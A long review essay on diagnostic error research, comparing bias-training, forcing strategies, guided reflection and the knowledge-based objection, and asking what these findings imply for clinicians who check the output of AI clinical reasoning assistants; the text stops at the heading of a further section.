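# Lessons from diagnostic error research for overseeing AI clinical reasoning assistants

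## Misdiagnosis, AI reasoning assistants and the clinician's task of checking them

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that a clinician missed, got wrong or reached too late, although the available information could have supported a better one. Over the past two decades, research on these errors has become its own field. Its familiar remedies are to train doctors to notice their biases, make them pause, ask a second doctor, and tell them how their past cases turned out. The people who designed these remedies had human mistakes in mind. Clinicians now also work with AI reasoning assistants, software that uses patient information to propose diagnoses or next steps. Most of these assistants run on a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots. They are often right, but their wrong answers usually come in the same fluent prose, and the clinician has to notice the mistake.

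### Defining and counting diagnostic errors

The standard reference on diagnostic error is *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care*, a 2015 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It defines diagnostic error as the failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Including communication made the definition broader than most earlier ones. Under it, a doctor who reads a scan correctly but never tells the patient the result has made a diagnostic error.

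Researchers have not settled on one definition of diagnostic error. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, list five in wide use, which differ enough to make error rates hard to compare. One of them, from the patient-safety researcher Hardeep Singh and colleagues, counts missed opportunities, which are cases where the evidence at the time would have allowed a correct or timely diagnosis, whether or not the patient came to harm. This definition is the fairer standard for judging anyone who checks their own diagnosis or an AI assistant's, because it excludes illnesses that nobody could have recognised yet.

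Diagnostic errors are harder to count than to define. In a chart review, clinicians read a patient's record and judge whether someone missed a diagnostic opportunity. A common tool, the revised Safer Dx instrument, has thirteen items that the reviewer rates from 1 to 7, and the rating on the last item determines whether the case counts as an error. The work is slow, and reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down. Malpractice claims are a ready-made collection of errors, but they over-represent the most harmful ones. Autopsies can reveal disease that no one suspected while the patient was alive, but they cover only some of the patients who died. Hospitals can also search their databases for warning signs, such as an unexpected return to the emergency department, or ask doctors to report their own errors, though doctors can't report errors they never learned about.

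The best-known figures for diagnostic error differ partly because they measure different things. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that Singh's group combined three large observational cohorts and estimated that diagnostic error affects 5.08% of US outpatients, or about 12 million adults a year. The rate looks higher for hospital patients. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the charts of 347 internal medicine inpatients at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%).

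A recent American study of medical inpatients used similar methods and found an error rate of 7%. Marx and colleagues attribute their higher rate of 15% to their review process and to a broader definition of error, which included missed opportunities even when no final diagnosis was reached. They add that their sample over-represented patients with psychiatric or cognitive disorders, who are at higher risk of misdiagnosis. Disagreement between reviewers also affects the rate. The two reviewers agreed on 86% of charts, but in nearly all of these neither saw an error. Both independently saw an error in only 18 patients. They identified most of the 52 errors by discussing cases on which they had first disagreed. The 15% rate is therefore a careful judgment by a small group of doctors, and another group could reasonably have reached a noticeably different figure.

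The third figure counts only deaths and permanent disabilities. David Newman-Toker and colleagues calculated that diagnostic error causes about 795,000 of these in the United States each year, with fifteen conditions accounting for more than half of the total. Most errors do not cause such serious harm. In the Swiss cohort, 43 of the 52 patients came to some harm, but only five to major harm. None of the three figures can be calculated from the others, and a hospital that halved its error rate might barely change its number of deaths if the errors it prevented were mild ones.

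### How a diagnosis goes wrong

To make a diagnosis, a clinician gathers findings from the patient's history and an examination, then forms a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them. Tests help distinguish between these conditions. The results change the list, and the clinician may ask more questions and order more tests until one explanation seems certain enough to treat. Mistakes can happen at any step, and a wrong diagnosis usually involves several. Marx and colleagues found an average of nearly seven contributing factors per error. The most common was a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis (40 of 52 patients), followed by a failure or delay in ordering the necessary tests (31 of 52).

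Psychologists describe two modes of diagnostic thinking. In the fast mode, doctors recognise patterns, as when an experienced doctor sees a rash and knows what it is. In the slow mode, they work through hypotheses deliberately. Sánchez describes expertise as moving between the two, with fast recognition drawing on "illness scripts", stored outlines of how a disease arises and what it looks like. The fast mode is efficient and mostly right, but many researchers have looked there for the origin of error.

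One of the Swiss patients, for example, arrived with a fever, a fast pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The team diagnosed erysipelas, a bacterial skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood marker that can point to clotting was very high, so they looked for clots. An ultrasound ruled out a clot in the deep veins of the leg, but they couldn't do the CT scan that could have shown one in the lungs because the patient was allergic to iodine. They gave blood thinners as a precaution. That night the patient's blood pressure fell and the patient needed oxygen. The team suspected a lung clot. Over the next few hours the skin changed and the pain grew out of proportion to the visible signs. The next morning surgeons operated for necrotizing fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue under the skin.

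Three biases fit this story. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer, here erysipelas. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking the alternatives, and nobody seems to have asked early on what else could blister a leg like that. Availability is judging something likely because it comes easily to mind, and the team had just been looking for a clot, so that explanation came easily when the patient got worse. These labels are guesses about what the clinicians were thinking. The chart reviewers could record only that the team put too much weight on a competing diagnosis and failed to consider the right one. The chart would have looked much the same if a doctor had simply known too little about necrotizing fasciitis, and researchers still dispute whether bias or missing knowledge causes more errors.

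### What AI reasoning assistants can do in 2026

In the simplest arrangement, a clinician describes the case to the assistant, which returns a ranked differential with reasons and suggested tests. More elaborate systems choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Published accuracy figures cover both kinds, and they mean little unless the reader knows what information the system had.

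The main study on real emergency patients tested o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took randomly selected patients who had come through the emergency department of a Boston hospital and been ill enough to need admission. *Science* published the final version in April 2026. The model received text straight from the electronic record at three moments:

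- At triage: age, sex, main complaint, the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis, urgency level, means of arrival and first vital signs.
- After the emergency physician's evaluation: the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's written reasoning.
- On admission to a ward or intensive care: the admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

Two experienced internists read the same text as o1 and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Two other physicians graded every list, limited to five diagnoses, without knowing which came from the model. At triage, o1's list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of the 76 published cases. The results table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) gives 55.3% for the better internist, and the medical reference service epocrates gives 50.0% for the other. The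 model's lead shrank as more information became available. In the 2024 version, which had 79 cases, the model reached 79.7% at admission and the internists reached 75.9% and 68.4%.

Those numbers are impressive, but someone who has to check the model should look at how often it failed. In a third of the triage cases, none of its five guesses was correct or close. The admission figure also slightly overstates the model's ability, because by then it was reading the conclusions of doctors who had examined the patient. However, o1 is now two years old, and newer models may do better.

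The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), started with much less information, only two or three sentences about a patient, and had to ask for the rest. A second AI model held the full case file and released a finding only in answer to a specific question or test order. If the original case never mentioned that test, the second model made up a result consistent with the rest of the file, so that a missing result would not reveal which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Inside MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of them is a devil's advocate, an old remedy for human bias, whose job is to spot anchoring and propose tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.

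The results appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a set of more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone. The Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that in practice specialists or whole teams would handle many of the difficult cases. It also attributes much of the system's gain to better underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. Results from the 2025 version are consistent with this. OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% of cases right, and adding the panel of simulated doctors in its lower-cost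 configuration raised that only to 79.9%, though it cut the estimated cost of each work-up from $7,850 to $2,397.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight studies published between 2024 and 2026, all of which found that AI alone outscored unaided physicians. Most used written or simulated cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only tests handicap doctors, because the format suits the AI and leaves doctors with no patient to look at or examine. This is a good objection to claims that the AI would beat the same doctors at the bedside, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI gives poor second opinions on a written record, which is how clinicians are actually using it. The objection also suggests that clinicians checking the AI may have an advantage over it when they can see and examine the patient themselves.

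High average accuracy leaves room for serious mistakes. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found that the models were consistently weakest at forming the differential, and better at naming the final diagnosis and planning treatment. This matters because an assistant could do the most to stop a doctor from fixing on the wrong idea by offering a good differential early. The 2025 NOHARM test gave 31 models questions from real primary care consultations, and their recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

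### The clinician as checker

A confident AI error is a wrong answer that the system states as firmly as a right one. This is a problem of calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system reports 70% confidence, it is correct about 70% of the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that assigns a bone marrow cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell, the cell type that matters in diagnosing the blood cancer multiple myeloma, and a 48% chance of being something else. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the doctor can't tell that the two probabilities were nearly equal. A language model's polished paragraph can hide the same kind of uncertainty.

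Such errors are dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A clinician may follow wrong advice, perhaps dropping a correct diagnosis of their own, or may miss something because the system did not flag it. With a reasoning assistant, the second error would mean never thinking of a disease because it was absent from the list. Sánchez cites small image-reading studies in which accuracy fell sharply both when the AI's suggestion was wrong and when the AI overlooked a cancer. Gitau expects the bias to be worst where people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system carries authority, conditions that all apply in an emergency department at night.

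Automation bias also overlaps with the older biases. Clinicians can anchor on an AI's answer if they see it first, and a short list of five diagnoses can encourage premature closure. This overlap is the main reason to think that remedies for the older biases might also help against automation bias.

US and EU law already depends on clinicians being able to do this checking. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies this condition in guidance finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and, as Gitau notes, makes human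 oversight a condition of deployment. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the Act's own term) and override its output. The article is not yet in force for AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a date of August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

Both rules rely on a clinician to read the AI's reasoning, spot the flaw and overrule it, but few people have measured how well clinicians do this. In the cases above, the physicians were wrong more often than the AI, so a clinician who overruled it freely would reject many correct answers to catch a few wrong ones. A useful remedy has to make clinicians doubt the system more when it is wrong than when it is right. Bias training, pauses, second opinions and feedback are meant to do something similar for doctors'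 own conclusions, with mixed success. Which of them, if any, also help clinicians catch errors that an AI states confidently?

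## The case for correcting biased thinking, and the objection that knowledge matters more

Training against bias is based on the idea that people misjudge things in predictable ways, so doctors can learn to recognise the situations where that is likely and think more carefully in them. Pat Croskerry, a professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, has made this case since the early 2000s, and many medical educators now teach it. Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University, also in Canada, and several colleagues think this training is largely wasted. They believe doctors go wrong mostly because they don't know enough about the disease in front of them or can't recall what they know. The two sides therefore disagree about how people catch a wrong diagnosis, including one that an AI has proposed.

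### Why biases might be correctable

Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, start from the distinction between fast and slow thinking. They cite a rule of thumb among psychologists that people spend about 95% of their time in the fast mode. That mode is largely unconscious, so a doctor who reaches a wrong answer this way seldom notices.

They define biases as "predictable deviations from rationality", and their argument depends on that predictability. If errors cluster in certain situations, a doctor can watch for those situations without spotting the error itself. Their list of high-risk situations, adapted from a checklist by the physician Mark Graber, is written as questions. Did someone hand this patient over to me from an earlier shift? Did the patient, a nurse or another doctor suggest the diagnosis? Has anyone interrupted me? Did I sleep badly? Is this a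 patient I don't like?

A doctor who answers yes should switch to the slow mode. Croskerry and his co-authors call the crucial step "decoupling", which means holding back the first answer long enough to work out alternatives. The doctor has to notice a reason for doubt, know a strategy for dealing with it, and be able to resist an answer that still feels right.

One of their cases illustrates the argument. A psychiatric hospital sent a 19-year-old woman to an emergency department to rule out pneumonia. She had a fast pulse and had been breathing fast, and staff put the breathing down to anxiety. She took birth control pills. She was impatient to leave, and the nurses found her difficult. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) examined her and found nothing remarkable. The chest X-ray showed no pneumonia, and the senior doctor agreed that she could go back. She collapsed on the pavement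 outside while waiting for her transfer, and died. The autopsy found massive blood clots in her lungs.

Emergency doctors learn early that fast breathing and a fast pulse in a woman on the pill can be signs of a blood clot, so these two doctors very probably knew it. But someone had asked them about pneumonia, and they answered that question correctly.

Reviews of past errors seem to show that such cases are typical. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, describe a study in which Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors at academic hospitals and attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite a review of malpractice claims over missed or delayed emergency diagnoses, in which 96%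 involved cognitive factors such as mistakes in judgment. Many position papers and expert guidelines still treat bias as a primary cause of medical error, according to *Clarifying the muddle* (2026), a paper on how to classify biases.

Croskerry and his co-authors were more careful than some of their followers. In 2013 they conceded that there was little direct evidence of bias in medical diagnosis, and that much of their case came from research in other fields. They also admitted that nobody can tell from a written case which mode of thinking the doctor was using.

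### Workshops, forcing strategies and guided reflection

The companion paper, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), describes learning to resist bias as a series of stages. A doctor goes from being unaware of bias to knowing about it, then to detecting it, deciding to change, starting a new habit and keeping it up. The paper lists more than two dozen strategies for moving people through these stages. Much of the research has focused on three of them.

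Bias workshops target the early stages. Typically, an instructor explains the fast and slow modes of thinking, names some common biases and shows how each has led to a missed diagnosis. The trainees then practise on cases and discuss where they went wrong. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) presents a current example, a lecture for first-year emergency residents in Dallas that also teaches them to recognise high-risk situations.

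Cognitive forcing goes further by giving doctors a rule that requires deliberate thought before an answer is final. One rule for hand X-rays is to look for a second fracture after finding the first. More general rules tell doctors to rule out the worst case, or to look for evidence against what they believe. All of these rules depend on the doctor remembering to apply them. The strongest form of forcing changes the environment so that safety doesn't depend on memory. For example, a hospital that removes concentrated potassium from its wards makes one kind of fatal mistake impossible there.

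In guided reflection, a doctor makes a diagnosis and then tests it against alternatives in writing. Sílvia Mamede, a co-author of both Croskerry papers who works at Erasmus University Rotterdam, has spent much of her career on this method. A version that she and her colleagues used in a trial in Brazil has these steps:

1. Read the case and write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings one would expect but that are missing.
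3. Do the same for each alternative diagnosis.
4. Rate how likely each diagnosis is.
5. Underline the findings that fit more than one diagnosis, and circle those that fit only one.
6. List the discriminating features, meaning the findings that point strongly to one diagnosis over the others.

Another of Croskerry's cases shows what the exercise can do. A 55-year-old man came to a walk-in clinic just before it closed, after a busy day. He had not had a bowel movement for four days, which was unusual for him. He also had pain in his lower back and lower abdomen, and some tingling in his legs. He thought he needed a stronger laxative. The doctor examined him briefly and found a soft abdomen, with mild tenderness low down that the doctor put down to a full bladder. The man went home with the laxative. If the doctor had stopped to reflect, the table might have looked like this:

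| | Simple constipation | Enlarged prostate blocking the bladder | Cauda equina syndrome (pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in favour | No bowel movement for four days; abdominal pain | Tenderness over the bladder; his age | Back pain; tingling legs; new constipation; tenderness over the bladder |
| Findings against | Tingling legs | Tingling legs | None in the notes |
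| Expected, but not in the notes | A cause, such as a new medicine | Trouble passing urine | Numbness around the groin; weak legs; trouble passing urine |

Constipation would probably still have been the most likely diagnosis because it is so common, but it doesn't explain the tingling. The doctor can use the bottom row to decide what to ask next, such as whether the man can pass urine normally and whether he feels any numbness when he sits or wipes. That night he could not urinate at all. Emergency doctors drained more than a litre from his bladder, and an MRI confirmed cauda equina syndrome. He recalled straining his back while lifting something four days earlier. Surgeons operated at once and he regained full control of his bladder, but a longer delay could have left him with a catheter for life.

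The weak point of the exercise is the top row of the table, because a doctor who has never heard of cauda equina syndrome, or doesn't think of it, can't fill in the last column. In Mamede's trial the booklet supplied the alternative diagnoses, but a tired doctor in a clinic would have to think of them alone.

### Trials of training, forcing and reflection

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested a workshop modelled on Croskerry's teaching with 191 final-year medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation. In the first week, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar about availability bias and "search satisficing", a form of premature closure in which the doctor finds one problem and stops looking for others. The students learned to monitor their own thinking, name the bias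 that might be affecting it and counter that bias, and they practised on cases with feedback. The other 46 had the time free for private study.

More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed computer-based cases that included an X-ray or a heart tracing. In two cases with a second diagnosis to find, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for it. Of those who looked, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the others found it. In two other cases, a common disease was the tempting answer but an uncommon one was correct. About 45% of each group got these right.

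The researchers also included two cases with no second diagnosis to find, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named one. Students could search harder, but they couldn't tell when searching was worthwhile. Both groups were more likely to add a second diagnosis when there wasn't one than to look for it when there was.

This was not a strong test. The researchers assigned students by rotation, training those in the first eight rotations but not those in the next three. Some later accounts wrongly describe the trial as randomised. The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. The researchers also doubted that one session could change a habit for weeks, although their earlier pilot study had found no benefit even immediately after training.

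If trainees forget a lesson, a reminder on the screen might work better. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, built one around the word SLOW. It asked doctors whether they were sure, told them to look for what was lacking or what might link the findings, and had them consider the opposite and the worst case. An online trial randomly assigned students and doctors to solve ten cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, with or without the tool. Those with the tool could not move on until they had worked through its prompts.

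People given the tool got an average of 2.8 cases right, against 3.1 for those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from nearly one case worse with the tool to about half a case better. Most of the 300 people who started gave up or typed nonsense, which left only 76 to analyse. The tool did not significantly slow anyone down, and the researchers suspected that some people had clicked through the prompts.

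O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors to think aloud while solving the cases. Most used the tool and liked it. The researchers judged that it made them more thoughtful and their plans safer, even when the diagnosis stayed wrong. Evaluating bias training by asking participants whether it helped can therefore mislead, because people may like a tool that doesn't correct their diagnoses.

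Guided reflection has done better. In one of Mamede's earlier experiments, residents who reflected on their first answers corrected errors caused by availability bias. Hartigan and colleagues describe another in which deliberate analysis made residents more accurate on complex cases but medical students less accurate. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a 2023 review, cites an experiment with dengue fever cases in which reflection did not always correct the errors caused by availability bias. The difference between residents and students suggests that people need to know something about the competing diseases before reflection helps.

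### How large the gains are

In 2019 the intensive care specialist Shivesh Prakash and two colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve diagnostic thinking, with 4,380 participants. The studies covered workshops, checklists, feedback, reflection and instructions to think analytically. Only the reflection studies were good enough and similar enough to combine. Guided reflection improved diagnosis with an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). The reviewers concluded that the effectiveness of most other strategies, including bias workshops, was unknown.

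Justine Staal and colleagues instead studied tools that doctors could use on the job. Their meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), started with 29 controlled experiments. In three, participants had trained with the tool beforehand, and excluding these made the results much more consistent. The other 26 gave an effect size of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29).

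An effect size of this kind is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

effect size = (average with the remedy − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The version Staal's group used, Hedges' g, adds a small correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means that the average doctor who reflects outscores about 65% of those who don't. At 0.20 the figure is 58%, and with no effect it would be 50%. The difference in correctly diagnosed cases depends on the test. In the SLOW trial, the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases out of ten. On that test, an effect of 0.38 would be a little over half a case in ten, and 0.20 about a third of a case.

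Trials can easily miss gains of this size. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Sherbino's trial had 191 people in total and the SLOW trial had 76, so neither can rule out a small benefit, though both are evidence against the large one that supporters of bias training hoped for. Staal and colleagues call the improvement they found small but clinically important. Since a reasoning tool costs little, that seems fair if it also works on real patients.

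It is hard to say whether correcting biased thinking helps doctors in practice, because most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are patient cases written for testing. Vignettes leave out some of the hardest parts of diagnosis, since the writer has already decided which findings to include and the text contains everything the reader needs. Experimenters also tell participants when to reflect, while doctors in a clinic have to recognise when to do so themselves. Test cases are also misleading far more often than the cases a doctor sees on an ordinary day. Doubting first impressions looks more useful when most of them are wrong than it would in a clinic, where most are right.

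Hartigan and colleagues add that most studies were small, took place at a single centre and enrolled students or residents. Vignettes might also understate a remedy's effect, since people taking an anonymous online test have less reason to try hard than a doctor with a sick patient. On balance, though, 0.38 and 0.20 are probably at the optimistic end of what to expect in practice.

### The objection that doctors lack knowledge

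Norman's group thinks these results are poor because the theory behind bias training is wrong. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that errors come from both fast and slow thinking, and usually happen because the doctor can't access the right knowledge. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) compare thinking to an engine and knowledge to its fuel. They argue that the engine is rarely at fault, so tuning it doesn't help much. By knowledge they mean partly what is in textbooks, but mainly the memories of past patients that let an experienced doctor recognise a disease.

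If fast thinking were the main source of error, slowing down should help. Pelaccia's group cites a series of studies in which giving doctors more time, or encouraging them to analyse, did not make them more accurate. In one recent experiment, residents and senior doctors judged whether heart tracings and chest X-rays were normal after seeing them for between a sixth of a second and one second. They were right roughly 70% to 83% of the time, and longer viewing helped only a little. In a companion experiment with up to 20 seconds of viewing, people given more time caught slightly more real abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed from five seconds onwards. However, spotting an abnormal image is a much narrower task than working through a confusing history, so these results don't show that extra time is useless for the harder task.

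They also dispute the evidence that bias causes most errors, which comes largely from reviewers who already know that the case went wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how far such reviewers can be trusted. They recruited 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so the participants were not beginners. The physicians read eight accounts of a doctor working up a case and marked on a list which biases they saw. Half the accounts ended with an outcome implying that the diagnosis was right, and the other half with one implying that it was wrong.

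The physicians saw an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied an error, but only 1.75 when it implied a correct diagnosis. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The physicians also couldn't agree on which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

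This result seriously weakens the retrospective evidence for bias. Graber's team knew that all 100 of its cases were errors. Croskerry and his co-authors also knew their case was an error when they listed framing, search satisficing and premature closure as the main biases of the doctor who sent the man home with a laxative. If the man had only been constipated, few people would have found fault with the same ten minutes in the clinic. Zwaan's experiment shows that people who read about a case afterwards are bad at identifying biases, but it can't show that biases are rare. Retrospective reviews that attribute errors to missing knowledge may be just as unreliable.

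The two explanations are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. Suppose the clinic doctor had learned about cauda equina syndrome at medical school but did not think of it that evening. Croskerry would call this premature closure, Norman would call it a failure to access knowledge, and both descriptions would fit. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* (2018) describes people thinking aloud as they answered multiple-choice questions about patients. The researchers noted biases in 59% of the responses and a flawed understanding of the medicine in 61%, so at least a fifth contained both. Sánchez reviewed the literature this year and concluded that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally to diagnostic failure.

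The practical question is which of the two a teacher can fix. Pelaccia's group advises people who supervise emergency residents not to teach general reasoning or debiasing strategies. Instead, the group recommends showing trainees many varied patients and giving feedback on each one. Trainees should also practise on different diseases mixed together, so that they learn to tell them apart. In one study of heart tracings, students who practised this way were about 50% more accurate on a new test.

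### A trial of knowledge as protection against bias

If Norman's side is right, teaching doctors about particular diseases should protect them against bias even if nobody mentions bias. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

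Each resident spent two hours on the reflection exercise described above. One group, chosen at random, worked on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea, and the other on diseases that cause jaundice. The residents filled in the tables, compared them with tables that four experts had completed, and marked the discriminating features missing from their own.

A week later, the researchers tried to bias the residents' diagnoses using two tasks presented as unrelated studies. In the first, residents judged whether the diagnosis given for each of several cases was likely to be correct. Each resident's set included a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, meant to put that disease in mind. All the residents then diagnosed the same six new cases. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three, which involved jaundice, looked like hepatitis, but none was either disease.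 A resident who had just read about hepatitis should be tempted to diagnose it in the three jaundice cases.

Residents who had not studied the relevant group of diseases were misled more often. On the cases designed to mislead them, they scored 0.24, where 1 meant every diagnosis was correct, while residents who had studied the diseases scored 0.40. Those who had studied also gave the tempting wrong answer half as often, an average of 0.30 times across three cases compared with 0.60. The two groups did not differ significantly on the three cases that were not designed to mislead (0.36 and 0.41).

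Mamede's team chose the word "immunising" partly because the protection applied only to the diseases studied. A resident who had spent two hours on jaundice was still easy to mislead about diarrhoea. This suggests that learning to resist a wrong diagnosis in one area does little to help in another. Even the protected residents got most of the study's deliberately difficult cases wrong, and nobody tested them after more than a week or on real patients.

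A second experiment that year, with 62 residents in Rotterdam, helps explain the result. Mamede and colleagues used a similar trap, then measured each resident's knowledge by showing them symptoms and giving them two seconds to decide whether each belonged to a given disease. Residents in the better-informed half fell for the trap an average of 0.35 times in four cases, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. The two groups had similar experience, and both spent about 80 seconds on each of these cases. Both also spent about four seconds longer on a case when the trap applied to them, as if they sensed that something was wrong, but only the better-informed residents could do much about it. Knowledge was not randomly assigned, so the two halves could have differed in other ways. The Brazilian trial, which did assign the teaching at random, also suggests that knowledge protects against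 this kind of error.

### The debiasers' reply

Supporters of bias training can accept all of this and still object to Norman's conclusion. Mamede's trial is good evidence that bias exists. The residents without the relevant teaching scored 0.24 on the cases with a trap and 0.41 on the others. Reading one irrelevant case a few minutes earlier had substantially reduced their accuracy. Lack of knowledge may have made them vulnerable to the bias, but the bias led them to the wrong answer.

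Supporters of bias training can also say that the failed trials tested something they never recommended. Croskerry and his co-authors wrote in 2013 that one-off training was unlikely to work, and a single 90-minute seminar is one-off training. Sherbino's group suggested that beginners might be the wrong audience, because they already reason mostly slowly and have few fast impressions to correct. Experts might benefit more. This reply would be stronger if somebody had run a long programme with experienced doctors and measured their errors. Hartigan and colleagues describe a longer curriculum that made residents better at recognising biases, but they did not examine whether the residents made fewer mistakes.

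Some trials have found a benefit. Hartigan and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Jenkins, in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on vignettes about bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, published this year, cites a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues, in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases. In both studies, though, the test cases contained the biases that the training had covered. Ginsburg reads the literature as mixed but tending to show a benefit across a variety of outcome measures. The choice of measure matters because defining anchoring in a written test is much easier than avoiding it.

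O'Sullivan and Schofield answer the knowledge objection more directly. They designed their ten cases not to require advanced knowledge, and still found no difference in error rates between junior and senior participants. If experience protected against these errors, the senior doctors should have done better. However, the sample was small, and some cases did require another kind of knowledge. Only one of the 74 people in the results tables solved the base-rate case, which required considering how common a condition is to begin with. The others' failure looks at least as much like a gap in statistical training as a bias.

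The evidence favours Norman's side on what to teach. Nobody has shown that general lessons about bias reliably make doctors more accurate, whereas two hours of teaching on a specific group of diseases clearly reduced the kind of error those lessons target. His side is less convincing when it treats bias as an unhelpful idea, because Mamede's experiments depended on that idea. Guided reflection, the remedy with the best record, follows advice from both sides. It interrupts the doctor's first impression, as Croskerry recommends, and then makes the doctor recall and compare knowledge about particular diseases, as Norman recommends.

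### Checking advice on an unfamiliar disease

Suppose an emergency doctor asks an AI assistant about a patient with an odd rash and abnormal blood results. The assistant confidently but wrongly names a rare blood disorder that the doctor last read about as a student.

If Croskerry is right, the doctor has a reasonable chance of catching the mistake. Croskerry's list includes a question about whether a patient, nurse or another physician suggested the diagnosis, and software could easily be added. A well-trained doctor would treat the suggestion as a reason to slow down, then look for findings that don't fit and rule out the most dangerous alternative. This doesn't require knowing much about rare blood disorders, so the training should help in every specialty. It might help most in unfamiliar ones, where the doctor has little else to rely on.

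On Norman's account, the doctor will probably miss the error. Slowing down helps only if the doctor knows which findings separate this disorder from similar ones. The doctor may feel uneasy and take longer, as the less knowledgeable residents in Rotterdam did, and still accept the wrong answer. Training doctors to be suspicious could even do harm, because a doctor who doubts the assistant but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will also reject correct advice, much as Sherbino's students found second diagnoses in patients who had only one. If this is right, doctors are worst at checking AI advice when they have the most reason to ask for it.

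An experiment could test the two predictions against each other. Researchers would give some doctors bias training and teach others the distinguishing features of one group of diseases. Both groups of doctors would then review AI advice containing deliberate errors about those diseases and others. If Croskerry is right, the doctors with bias training should catch more errors about both sets of diseases without rejecting more correct advice. Norman's view implies that the doctors taught the features will do better, but only on the diseases they studied.

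An assistant could also supply the missing knowledge by listing the main alternative diagnoses and the findings that would tell them apart. Sánchez expects AI support to help most when it provides this kind of information, but found no study that had tested this directly. However, a system that is wrong about the diagnosis may also be wrong about the findings that distinguish it, and a doctor working outside their own field would have to check those too.

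## The case for diagnostic time-outs and checklists

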